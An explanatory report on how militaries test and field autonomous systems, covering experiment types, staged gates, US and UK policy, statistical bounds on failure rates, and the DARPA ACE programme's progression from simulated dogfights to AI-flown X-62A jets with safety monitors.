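# Staged Experiments and Demonstrations for Fielding Military Autonomous Systems

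## What a military experimentation campaign is

A military experimentation campaign is a planned series of experiments in which each event builds on the results of the last. Armed forces run such campaigns before fielding a new system (issuing it to units for real operations), and they did so long before computers. In November 1910 an aircraft took off from a wooden ramp on a US Navy cruiser. Two months later the pilot Eugene Ely landed on another cruiser, stopping against cables tied to sandbags. That ship's captain was sure in 1911 that aeroplanes would be useful for scouting but doubted that they would ever be worth much for bombing, and the landing alone could not have shown him otherwise. The National Research Council's *The Role of Experimentation in Building Future Naval Forces* (2004) describes what came next. Navy aircraft joined the fleet's winter exercises in 1913, where a scouting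 plane transmitted a wireless report that the flagship never received. In the war games of 1929 the carrier *Saratoga* launched 69 aircraft in darkness and bad weather for a mock strike that, in theory, destroyed the Panama Canal.

Numrich and Woods (2024), in *Exploiting Experimentation*, add some conditions to the basic definition. Someone must manage and fund the whole series, the results must feed back into the original idea, and the idea must be allowed to fail. Numrich and Woods both work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon. They complain that the US military too often ends up with separate events from which analysts try to draw a conclusion afterwards.

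### Autonomy, AI and the systems under test

A machine is autonomous when people delegate a task to it and it works without outside control. AI is one way to do the task. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) separates the two because tests of an AI component measure how well it performs, while tests of an autonomous system measure whether the whole system achieves its mission. Either can exist without the other. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and attack radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s, well before modern machine learning, while a program that summarises intelligence reports uses AI but does not control any equipment.

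An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A decision-support system sorts information or proposes targets or plans, but leaves the decision to a person.

These categories are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission alone. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still had to approve each attack. The drone was semi-autonomous more because of policy than engineering, so a trial that included the approval step would be weak evidence of how the drone would perform without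 it. Decision support is also moving toward autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that foresees AI starting actions while humans monitor. The Pentagon responded that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

### Three kinds of experiment

US defence researchers usually sort experiments into discovery, hypothesis-testing and demonstration. In *Discovery Experimentation Campaign*, Numrich and Woods take this scheme from a Pentagon research programme's code of best practice.

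In a discovery experiment, organisers watch people use something new to learn whether it has any military value and how troops might employ it. The results need not be repeatable. The same presentation describes a discovery experiment on close air support, in which aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops. It explored letting a controller on the ground steer a weapon after an aircraft had released it from a safe distance. The researchers looked for an Army or Air Force computer model that included close air support, found none, and went straight to a simulator with human operators. Controllers who were all instructors with several combat deployments completed 31 runs over three trials. The team counted how many weapons one controller could handle and asked which tasks were hard. The runs revealed needs in training and in the chain of command that nobody had foreseen. But the simulator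 had no model of the electromagnetic environment, so the team could not learn how jamming would affect a weapon that depends on a radio link.

A hypothesis-testing experiment starts from an if-then statement, such as "if one operator supervises eight drones instead of four, the operator will miss more false alarms." The experimenters vary the number of drones, hold other conditions as steady as they can, and record the result. This kind of experiment needs valid and repeatable data, and is the only one of the three that can properly establish cause and effect.

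A demonstration is an event meant to show that a system can do a particular task. The technology is already well established, and the organisers usually choose the scenario and participants to suit it. Success proves that the task is possible but gives almost no information about how often the system would fail elsewhere.

In a campaign, discovery narrows a vague idea into a hypothesis, tests find the hypothesis's limits, and a demonstration shows a prototype to the people who would use or buy it. Numrich and Woods want critics to challenge the idea at every step. They fault the version common in defence procurement, which runs from concept to product without such challenges or any way to return to an earlier step.

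Unlike an experiment, an exercise is meant to train people and units. Its commander wants it to run well, whereas an experimenter may learn most when it does not. Philip Morse and George Kimball, pioneers of operations research, warned in 1946 that operational experiments were "of no use whatever" if handled as ordinary tactical exercises. A formal test has a standard to meet. Developmental testing is done while a system is being developed, to find faults and check it against its specification. In operational testing, ordinary military users run the system in realistic conditions to judge whether it is fit for use. "Trial" is a looser term for any event in which people run a system under stated conditions to learn how it behaves. One event may serve several purposes, and the label used in a press release is not a reliable guide to them.

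### From simulation to service

The stages below become more expensive and more realistic as they progress. Gates separate the stages. A gate is a decision point at which a system must meet stated conditions before it moves on.

| Stage | What it adds | Risks it can expose | Question at the next gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A software model of the system and its surroundings, which testers can run many times | Errors of logic; rare combinations of events | Can the software safely control a real vehicle? |
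| Surrogate platform | A cheaper or safer vehicle that carries the autonomy software first | Noisy sensors, delays and physical effects missing from the model | Is it ready for the intended vehicle? |
| Live trial at a range | The intended vehicle, and perhaps its weapons, in a closed area | Hardware faults, lost data links, unsafe weapon release | Can it operate near other units? |
| Force-on-force exercise | A live opponent who is free to choose its own moves | Jamming, decoys and tactics that the designers did not foresee | Is it still useful when someone resists it? |
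| Operational test | Ordinary users and realistic conditions | Poor training, misplaced trust, breakdowns | Is it fit for use, and for which tasks? |
| Limited fielding | Real operations by a few units | Conditions that no range reproduces | Expand, restrict or withdraw? |
| Monitoring in service | Records of daily use | Effects of software updates, new places and new enemy methods | Does it need retesting? |

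The opposing force, which some sources call the red force, is the unit that plays the enemy in a force-on-force exercise. A system that passes the gates receives an operating envelope, which is the range of tasks, places and conditions in which it has been shown to work and may be used. Developers may also write an assurance case, a structured argument that links the test evidence to the claim that the system is acceptable for a stated use.

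No stage makes the earlier ones redundant. Numrich and Woods note that simulations represent physical objects well but represent fog, rain, communications and enemy interference poorly. Wargames add human judgement but usually lack a plan for collecting data. Live exercises show real tactical performance, but only at one place and in that day's weather. Tests on a surrogate vehicle can also mislead, because software that drives a light test vehicle safely may brake or turn too late in a heavier one.

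A US submarine sonar programme of the 1990s followed the early stages of a campaign in order. According to the National Research Council, an independent party first tested each new algorithm in a laboratory, using recordings made at sea. Algorithms that did well moved on to controlled experiments at sea. Engineers then corrected the faults, tested the complete system from end to end, and installed improvements in batches. The later checks were less strict. In 2002 the Pentagon's own test office reported that the Navy was deploying the sonar in growing numbers without adequate testing, because submarines and time were short. The Navy Secretary replied that the risks were acceptable given the war on terrorism. Officials can let a system advance by accepting a risk as well as by removing it, and outsiders cannot easily tell which they have done.

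The council also listed five conditions under which experiments change what militaries field. They are a serious problem, available technology, committed leaders, a suitable organisation and steady funding, and none concerns the quality of the evidence.

Practice falls short of the staged approach both early in development and after deployment. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in December 2025 that the written policies covering most weapons spending largely lacked early involvement of testers, repeated testing and regular feedback from users. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a small survey of ten officials on ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once it was in use. Some of the projects were at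 an early stage, and ten is a tiny sample of more than 300, but monitoring is one of the Pentagon's stated principles.

Programs use some gates to decide funding as well as safety. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports on Project Agincourt, a US effort begun in September 2026. Its leaders say they will use performance in competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. Because combat is part of the evaluation, troops encounter some faults before testers do.

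### The formal gates

The Pentagon first issued **Directive 3000.09**, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It sets up two senior reviews. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, a second panel decides, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

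The testing requirement, reproduced in the Department of Defense guidebook, covers hardware, software and cyber defences. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour. Testing continues after the first operational test. When engineers change the software, testers must check that critical safety features still work. If the change creates a new operating state, such as a new mode for searching or attacking, that state needs its own tests. A change in how the weapon moves between states can require a new operational test of the whole system. The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more testing.

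CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that cyber weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, as are some supervised defences, such as those that protect crewed ships and bases from incoming missiles. Officials can also waive the reviews for urgent military need. Breaking Defense describes the 2023 revision as a clarification that imposed no major new limits but included a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to guide programmes through it.

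Directive 3000.09 is often misdescribed, sometimes by the department itself. In 2026 an official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a human operator has always been "in the loop" under the directive. CSIS wrote before the 2023 revision that the phrase appeared nowhere in the department's policy, and the current standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not mean constant control. It is hard to judge how demanding the directive's reviews are in practice. FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported before the revision that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that officials said little about which weapons have gone through it.

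The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the policy to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether the deadline left enough time to study dangers such as friendly fire, and asked how the new text would guard against them. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update. As of December 2026, the January 2023 text therefore remains the latest public version, though an unpublished revision may exist.

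Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. It doesn't prescribe a method or require the state to publish the result. Lawyers reviewing an autonomous weapon depend heavily on testers, because they need evidence of how the weapon behaves to judge whether it can distinguish soldiers from civilians. A software update can make an earlier determination unreliable.

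The United Kingdom is bound by the protocol. The United States never ratified it but reviews new weapons under its own policy, and it has shortened the process for counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* (ExecutiveGov) describes a memo of 28 September 2026 under which legal reviews should take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. The memo also bars a service from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The Pentagon issued a corrected copy in November, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), so the final details may differ.

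Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936) is the UK Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI. It is broader than the American directive because it covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems that don't fire weapons. Defence organisations must name a senior officer responsible for AI and assess each project's ethical risks, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. An article published after September 2025 on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, summarises the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and cites version 1.1, dated 13 November 2024. That version is the best available guide to the rule in December 2026, though the ministry may have amended it since.

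### Why allies experiment together

Few countries have a range with enough empty land, sea and airspace to fly armed drones and jam radio signals, and even fewer have one in every climate where their forces might fight. Sharing ranges with allies spreads the cost and exposes a system to more kinds of terrain and weather. Data is also scarce. A program that recognises vehicles needs images of many types of vehicle, from many angles and in bad light, and each ally holds recordings that the others lack.

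Interoperability, the ability of systems from different makers or countries to exchange data and work together, is the hardest thing to test alone. Two drones may each pass every national test and still handle map references or message formats differently, and engineers often find the mismatch only when they connect the real equipment. It helps that the allies share some of their methods. Numrich and Woods note that the Pentagon's definition of experimentation comes from a 2006 guide by The Technical Cooperation Program, through which Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States pool defence research.

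Allies apply different standards when deciding whether to field an autonomous system. The United States asks for appropriate human judgement and the United Kingdom for appropriate human oversight, while NATO's principles refer to judgement, care and clear human responsibility. A joint trial can supply evidence to all the governments involved, but each decides for itself whether that evidence is enough to field the system.

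## How much a successful trial can prove

Governments that share the data from a joint trial must still decide how much a good result proves. Suppose a drone completes all 29 of its test missions. A drone that fails one mission in 50 on average would do the same more than half the time, so the perfect score cannot show that the drone never fails. It can only rule out failure rates high enough to make 29 straight successes very unlikely.

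### The failure-rate bound

Let p be the chance that a system fails on any one run. It succeeds with probability 1 − p and, if the runs are independent, it succeeds n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers conventionally reject any value of p that would make such a good result less than 5% likely. The largest value that they cannot reject is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 29 runs this comes to about 9.8%. The testers can therefore rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence, but they cannot rule out 8% or 5%. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs.

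If one run fails, the testers need the probability of seeing at most one failure. That adds the n different ways in which a single run can go wrong:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

With p set at 10%, the smallest whole number of runs that brings the left side down to 0.05 is 46.

| Failure rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
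| Above 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The 95% describes the test method, not the particular drone. A drone with a true failure rate of 10% would pass the 29-run test less than one time in 20. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this drone's failure rate is below 10%, because that chance also depends on what the testers knew beforehand. The number of runs needed also depends on the confidence level. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) notes that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components. By that standard, seven clean runs would be enough to rule out a 10% failure rate.

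Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death before testers could say with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Military testers have the same difficulty with any failure that is rare but serious, such as an attack on friendly troops, and they also use up some of the weapons they test.

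Strict tests also reject many good systems. A system that fails once in 1,000 runs fails a tenth as often as the 1% limit allows, yet it has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. Programme managers then have a reason to ask for more runs. The table's right-hand column is valid only if the testers decided in advance to allow one failure. If they plan for 29 clean runs and extend the test to 46 runs after a failure, a drone that fails 10% of the time passes about 7% of the time instead of 5%.

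### When the assumptions fail

The formula holds only if the runs are independent, the software stays the same, and the test conditions resemble those in actual use. Field trials often violate all three assumptions.

Runs are not independent when a shared condition affects their results. Suppose a team flies 30 clean runs over six days, and each day's wind and light largely determine whether that day's flights succeed. The team then has closer to six independent results than 30, and six clean runs rule out only failure rates above 39%, at 95% confidence. The problem is more extreme when 30 drones launch together as a swarm on one radio network.

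Developers also change software during a trial, because early tests are meant to find faults. If they install a patch after the 20th of 29 clean runs, only the last nine use the final version, and nine clean runs alone rule out only failure rates above 28%. After a failure and repair, it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and to assume that the repair changed nothing, than to restart the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright to this effect. If the count restarts after every failure, a drone that fails one run in ten, and that no repair improves, will still achieve 29 clean runs in a row after an average of about 200 runs in total.

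*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states that each situation must occur in testing with the same probability as in real operation. For example, a drone might never fail when its radio link is clear but fail on half of its missions under jamming. If the enemy jams 60% of missions, the drone's overall failure rate is 30%. A trial without jamming would show no failures, however long it lasted.

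Even a trial that accurately reproduces the planned conditions can go out of date, because troops find new uses for their equipment. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for stationary targets such as buildings. Operators later learned to use it against moving vehicles. An autonomous system may have no operator in continuous control to adapt it, so the department expects that testers will have to prove that each new use works. Opponents also adapt, and a trial cannot include tactics they invent afterwards.

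### Faults that pass through every stage

Testing a system in stages, from simulation to service, should help because a later stage can catch faults that an earlier one missed. Suppose a new system has 100 faults and passes through three stages, each of which catches 60% of the faults that reach it. If the stages work independently, 40 faults remain after the first stage and 16 after the second, and 6.4% of the original faults get through the third and reach the troops.

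Now suppose that all three stages take place in mild weather, and that 20 of the 100 faults appear only in heavy rain. Each stage, used alone, still catches 60 faults, so its record looks no worse, but all 60 come from the 80 faults that can appear in mild weather, a catch rate of 75%. After three stages, 1.25 of those 80 faults and all 20 rain faults remain, for a total of 21.25, over three times as many as before. A fourth stage in mild weather would remove about one more fault, while a single stage in heavy rain that caught 60% of the rain faults would remove 12.

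If testers don't know how much the faults each stage misses overlap, the share of faults that survives could be anything from zero to 40%. It is 40% if every stage misses the same faults, because the second and third stages then catch nothing that the first missed.

A different kind of check can find safety problems that the required processes miss. The Department of Defense describes a project to test an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, which had already been through its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. Before the test flights, a team of experts examined how the aircraft, its software and its human controllers could give one another unsafe commands. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. For instance, some handovers between human and software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make a handover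 safe was possibly unsafe itself. One case cannot show how often this happens, but repeating the earlier checks would probably not have found these problems.

### Software updates and selected winners

After an update, or a change of place or season, earlier test results keep some value, but testers cannot be sure how much. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, argue against the two usual answers, keeping all the earlier evidence or discarding it. In their example, a self-driving car has operated in winter and must now operate in summer. An assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because adverse situations fall from 14% of the total to 9%. Under the most pessimistic assumptions that fit the assessor's beliefs, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

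With 200 summer scenarios completed without a failure, the 1,000 winter ones raise confidence that the car fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios from about 84% to 90%, after which more winter driving adds little. The example assumes that the software stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work, so the ratio of 120 per 1,000 can't be applied to a patched drone. The old evidence counts only because the assessor has reason to think that the new conditions are no worse, but an army that moves a drone from a quiet range to a jammed front line usually has reason to think they are worse.

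Competitions create a different problem, which statisticians call a selection effect. Picking the highest score selects for luck as well as skill. Suppose 20 companies each enter a drone, every drone has a 50% chance of hitting its target on each attempt, and each gets ten attempts. On average, the best score will be almost eight out of ten. The organisers will seem to have found an excellent drone, but in service it will hit half the time, like all the others.

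The effect also weakens the failure-rate bound. A drone that fails on 10% of runs has less than a 5% chance of completing 29 runs without a failure, but among 20 such drones there is a 62% chance that at least one will do so. The organisers could allow for this by demanding 57 clean runs from every entrant. They would need far fewer runs if they used the competition only to choose a winner, then gave the winner 29 new runs and ignored its earlier score. Selection is more useful when the drones differ in real quality, unlike in this example, but the winning score still tends to overstate the winner's quality, especially when there are many entrants and few runs.

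### What the Pentagon recommends

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook gives government test teams nonbinding advice on these problems. It covers machines that act physically, but not software that only advises people. The department starts from the view that no single method can produce enough evidence. Weather, terrain, bystanders and enemy actions can combine into billions or trillions of situations, and repeating one of them many times provides little evidence about the rest.

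It proposes alternating between many cheap simulations and a few expensive but accurate live runs. Testers first run the simulations, set aside conditions in which the system always fails or easily succeeds, and use live runs to examine the conditions in between. When a live result contradicts the simulation, the cause is usually a flaw in the simulation's assumptions, so the testers correct it and run the batch again. This method is good for finding faults but not for measuring a failure rate, because testers choose hard cases on purpose. Those cases do not occur at the rate they would in war, so the success rate in them does not belong in the formula above. A campaign also needs some runs that resemble ordinary use.

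Several of the recommended methods make tests more realistic at a tolerable cost. One is to test the autonomy software on surrogate platforms. Engineers might start with a foam hobby aircraft, move to a small drone such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, and then use the X-62A, a converted fighter, before installing the software in the intended aircraft. The department acknowledges that the results may not carry over to the final platform, and that good surrogates need early investment and specialist staff.

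Live-virtual-constructive testing combines real equipment, simulators that people operate, and forces that exist only in a computer. A real drone can react to simulated missiles that would be too dangerous or expensive to fire. The department lists its limits as the accuracy of the simulated parts, the difficulty of connecting everything and the cost of the tools. In adversarial testing, simulated enemy forces and hostile AI probe the system for weaknesses. This is the most direct way to address the shortcomings of trials in quiet conditions, but it relies on guesses about enemy behaviour, which may be wrong. It also costs money and wears out equipment, so testers may need spare systems.

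For systems that keep changing, the Department of Defense recommends performance growth curves. Testers plot measures such as major failures, losses of control and wrong decisions over time, and use the trend to estimate when the system will be good enough. A badly chosen model or imprecise estimates can make the forecast unreliable, and some simple models do not suit complex systems. The department also warns that most of these models do not account for changes in the environment. Improvement during summer trials at one range is therefore weak evidence of how the system will perform in winter somewhere else. Developers can reduce retesting by keeping safety-critical code separate, so that changes to other code need only limited tests, but this requires a modular design and more work at the start.

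Testing after acceptance, once troops have the system, includes constant monitoring, regular tests in realistic scenarios and teams that deliberately try to make the system fail. The department accepts that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that many of the most serious failures are very rare. A fleet that flies 3,000 monitored missions can support a claim about a 0.1% failure rate, which few prototype trials could do. The drawbacks the department lists are the continuing cost, possible disruption to operations and the risk of exposing sensitive data. Some faults will also come to light only after they have harmed someone.

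Two other methods reduce the evidence needed by limiting what the system may do. Task-based certification approves a system for one task at a time, much as human operators earn licences. A drone might be certified to patrol a coast in daylight well before it is certified to attack. Testers then have a narrower range of conditions to sample. But realistic scenarios and suitable measures are hard to design, the method can take considerable resources, and judgements of complex tasks are partly subjective. The method also assumes that the system will keep improving, which not every programme needs.

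Runtime assurance adds separate, predictable software that monitors the autonomy during operation and can take over, for example to turn an aircraft back at a boundary. According to the Department of Defense, certifiers can ask for weaker evidence about the autonomy once testers have validated this monitor. Part of the burden of proof then shifts to the monitor, which needs tests of its own. The monitor also uses computing power and makes the system more complex. The department calls defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time a significant challenge. A rule for recognising a lawful target, for example, is harder to write than a limit on altitude. A monitor that relies on the same camera as the autonomy may also miss what the autonomy misses.

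### Assurance cases

An assurance case brings the separate results together. Its writers begin with a claim, such as "this drone can safely attack armoured vehicles by itself, in daylight, inside a marked area." They divide it into smaller claims: the drone recognises such vehicles, it stays inside the area, and it breaks off when it loses its navigation signal. For each smaller claim, they give evidence and explain why it supports the claim. They also record "defeaters", reasons the argument might be wrong. If every trial took place in dry weather, the writers must find other evidence about rain or restrict the claim to dry weather.

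The Department of Defense recommends building the case alongside the system, but concedes that this takes time and money and that cases for complex systems become hard to manage. It is also hard to judge how much confidence the whole argument deserves when parts of it rest on opinion, and a tidy structure can make thin evidence look stronger than it is.

Updates can also leave a case describing a system that no longer exists. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes labeling each piece of evidence with the exact configuration tested, an expiry date and the components on which the result depends. Installing a new camera would then invalidate only the results that depend on the camera. Srivastava has not yet tested whether such records lead to better decisions.

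## AI pilots, from simulated dogfights to uncrewed combat aircraft

The US effort to let AI fly combat aircraft has gone from simulation to a production decision in about six years, and it shows which test results stay useful from one stage to the next. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019 to give pilots good reason to trust autonomous aircraft. DARPA chose the dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, as the test problem, and planned to run the AI first in simulation, then on small uncrewed aircraft, and finally on full-size jets.

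### The AlphaDogfight Trials

A simulated contest came first, and *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and practice opponents. Eight teams, from small companies to Lockheed Martin, entered programs that fought APL's in November 2019 and January 2020 and one another in May 2020. A three-day final followed that August. The leading teams used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

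The simulated aircraft fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its enemy was inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its nose, at a distance d of between 500 and 3,000 feet. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, whose program for Lockheed Martin came second, give the damage per second as

(3000 − d) / 2500

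which is 1 at 500 feet, 0.4 at 2,000 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. A fight ended when one aircraft had taken too much damage or dropped below 1,000 feet, or after five minutes.

Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4 in the last round. Its program then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, and won all five fights. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Heron's program flew straight at its enemies while firing and sometimes passed within 100 feet of them. Training rules normally keep human pilots 500 feet apart and forbid head-on attacks, partly because a pilot who destroys an enemy at close range may fly into the debris.

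If the five fights were independent, they rule out only a loss rate above 45% for the AI against that pilot in that simulator. But Lockheed Martin's program also beat a graduate of the course 5–0, so luck is an unlikely explanation. A more serious problem is that the simulator gave each program its opponent's position, speed, direction and remaining health 50 times a second, with no sensor error. APL tried to show Banger the same information, but a person had to read it from a display. An Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event told Aviation Today (2020) that the AI's aim was "superhuman", but that no one has perfect information in real combat.

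Pope and colleagues also found that the same program, given the same inputs, could produce slightly different outputs on different graphics processors. The differences were around one part in a million, but at 50 decisions a second they grew and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team retrained its program on rounded numbers to make the results match across processors.

### Skipping a stage

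The next phase of ACE was to use small propeller and jet aircraft, TWZ reported, but DARPA skipped it. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the programme's manager, said that a modified F-16 called the X-62A had let the team go directly to a full-size jet, which saved a year or more. Engineers can program the X-62A to handle like other aircraft, and it has two seats, so a safety pilot can take over from the AI. The team lost the chance to find faults on cheaper aircraft, but it got data from a real fighter sooner, and results from a small propeller aircraft might not have applied well to a fighter anyway.

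In December 2022 four developers (EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL) flew their programs on the X-62A over several days, against simulated enemies and with simulated weapons. Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations. Engineers had already corrected one large difference. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the AI had consistently beaten human pilots in simulations that had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. In those simulations, the software was free to make turns that could break a real F-16. The team added the rules before the live flights.

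The first dogfights against a crewed F-16 followed in September 2023 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The AI began with defensive manoeuvres, moved to attacks and ended with nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, said even the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act, so the safety pilots had very little time to correct a mistake at that range.

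The pilots never needed to use the safety switch during the dogfights. The whole campaign took 21 flights, during which the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024). In one four-week period, the team changed more than 30,000 lines and up to 8 million numerical settings in each AI program, Shield AI said in The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024). Engineers often made changes overnight and uploaded them while the X-62A was taxiing or already in the air, Aerospace America reported.

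The software changed so often that the 21 flights cannot be counted as repeated trials of one system. Even if a single unchanged program had flown them all, a clean record would rule out only failure rates above 13% per flight. It would also help to know how often the automatic limits disconnected the AI, because a pilot has no reason to use the switch once that has happened.

Officials refused to disclose who won. Hefron told Defense One (2024) that the purpose was to find a way to test AI safely in air combat. Kendall said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but it's unclear whether he meant the simulations or the flights. The public evidence from 2023 therefore covers safety under test conditions, not how well the AI fights.

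Air Force Secretary Kendall flew in the X-62A in May 2024. The AI responded to a simulated threat, and neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to the Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*. The flight was a demonstration and probably did more to build political confidence than to add technical evidence.

### How the AI learned the rules

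The ACE team trained and tested its programs on flight limits, on avoiding the ground and other aircraft, and on combat rules such as having a clear line of fire, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). The details for the X-62A are not public, but Lockheed Martin's program for the 2020 contest shows how a rule can enter the training. The program lost reward for flying too low. At a height of h feet, the penalty was

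4 × [1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−(h − 1300)/20))]

or about 0.03 at 1,400 feet, 2 at 1,300 feet and nearly 4 at 1,200 feet. It became severe well before the limit of 1,000 feet.

Penalizing an AI pilot during training for flying too low makes the mistake less likely but does not rule it out. The version that Lockheed Martin entered in the final lost none of its 300 evaluation fights by flying too low, but a later version with the same penalty lost three that way. Because an update can bring back a fault that earlier training seemed to have removed, the ACE team did not rely on training alone.

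Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, said the AI flew a real aircraft only after simulations showed that it was routinely safe. Software from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory connected each AI program to the aircraft. It also contained the training rules and safety protocols, which the laboratory checked before flights. The X-62A has its own system for disconnecting the AI. This protection let engineers update a program and fly it again within hours, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory.

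Uncrewed aircraft have no safety pilot, so automatic protections matter more. Slides published by MIT (2024) describe these protections for the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet that flew with a neural network in control. Engineers trained the network to stay within limits, and separate software reduced any excessive command to the permitted range. If the aircraft still exceeded its speed or altitude limits, the software disabled the network.

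*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* takes this further by correcting commands before the aircraft reaches a limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights of the X-62A in September 2024 with a method called a control barrier function. In its simplest form, engineers define a number h that is positive inside a limit and zero at the edge, and the software allows a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

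where α is a constant that the engineers choose. Suppose h is the height above a minimum altitude and α is 0.1 per second. The aircraft may descend at 500 feet per second when it is 5,000 feet above the minimum, but at only 50 feet per second when it is 500 feet above. The system passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. But a human was flying, and an AI might push against the limits in ways that a human would not think of.

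Such safeguards can't yet replace certification. Valpiani said in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) that there was no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

### Real sensors and ordinary F-16s

In April 2026 the X-62A's AI completed 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 training jet in eight flights, using live data from an infrared pod, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. Having to find the opponent with a real sensor removed the most obvious unrealistic feature of the 2020 contest. A second set of tests that month examined safety rules that keep autonomous aircraft within operator-set limits. After a campaign in simulation, the X-62A has also flown Lockheed Martin's missile-evasion software through more than 100 test points, according to Army Recognition.

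The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, so the Air Force and DARPA have also converted standard F-16s under a programme called VENOM. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI program had flown one of them at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The pilot can pass control to the AI and take it back with a switch, and the conversion leaves the jet's core software unchanged. With several such aircraft, testers can put more than one AI in the air at once, which DARPA plans to do in a follow-on programme on combat beyond visual range. Valpiani said that many hard questions remained about how well AI would perform in such combat and how far people could trust it.

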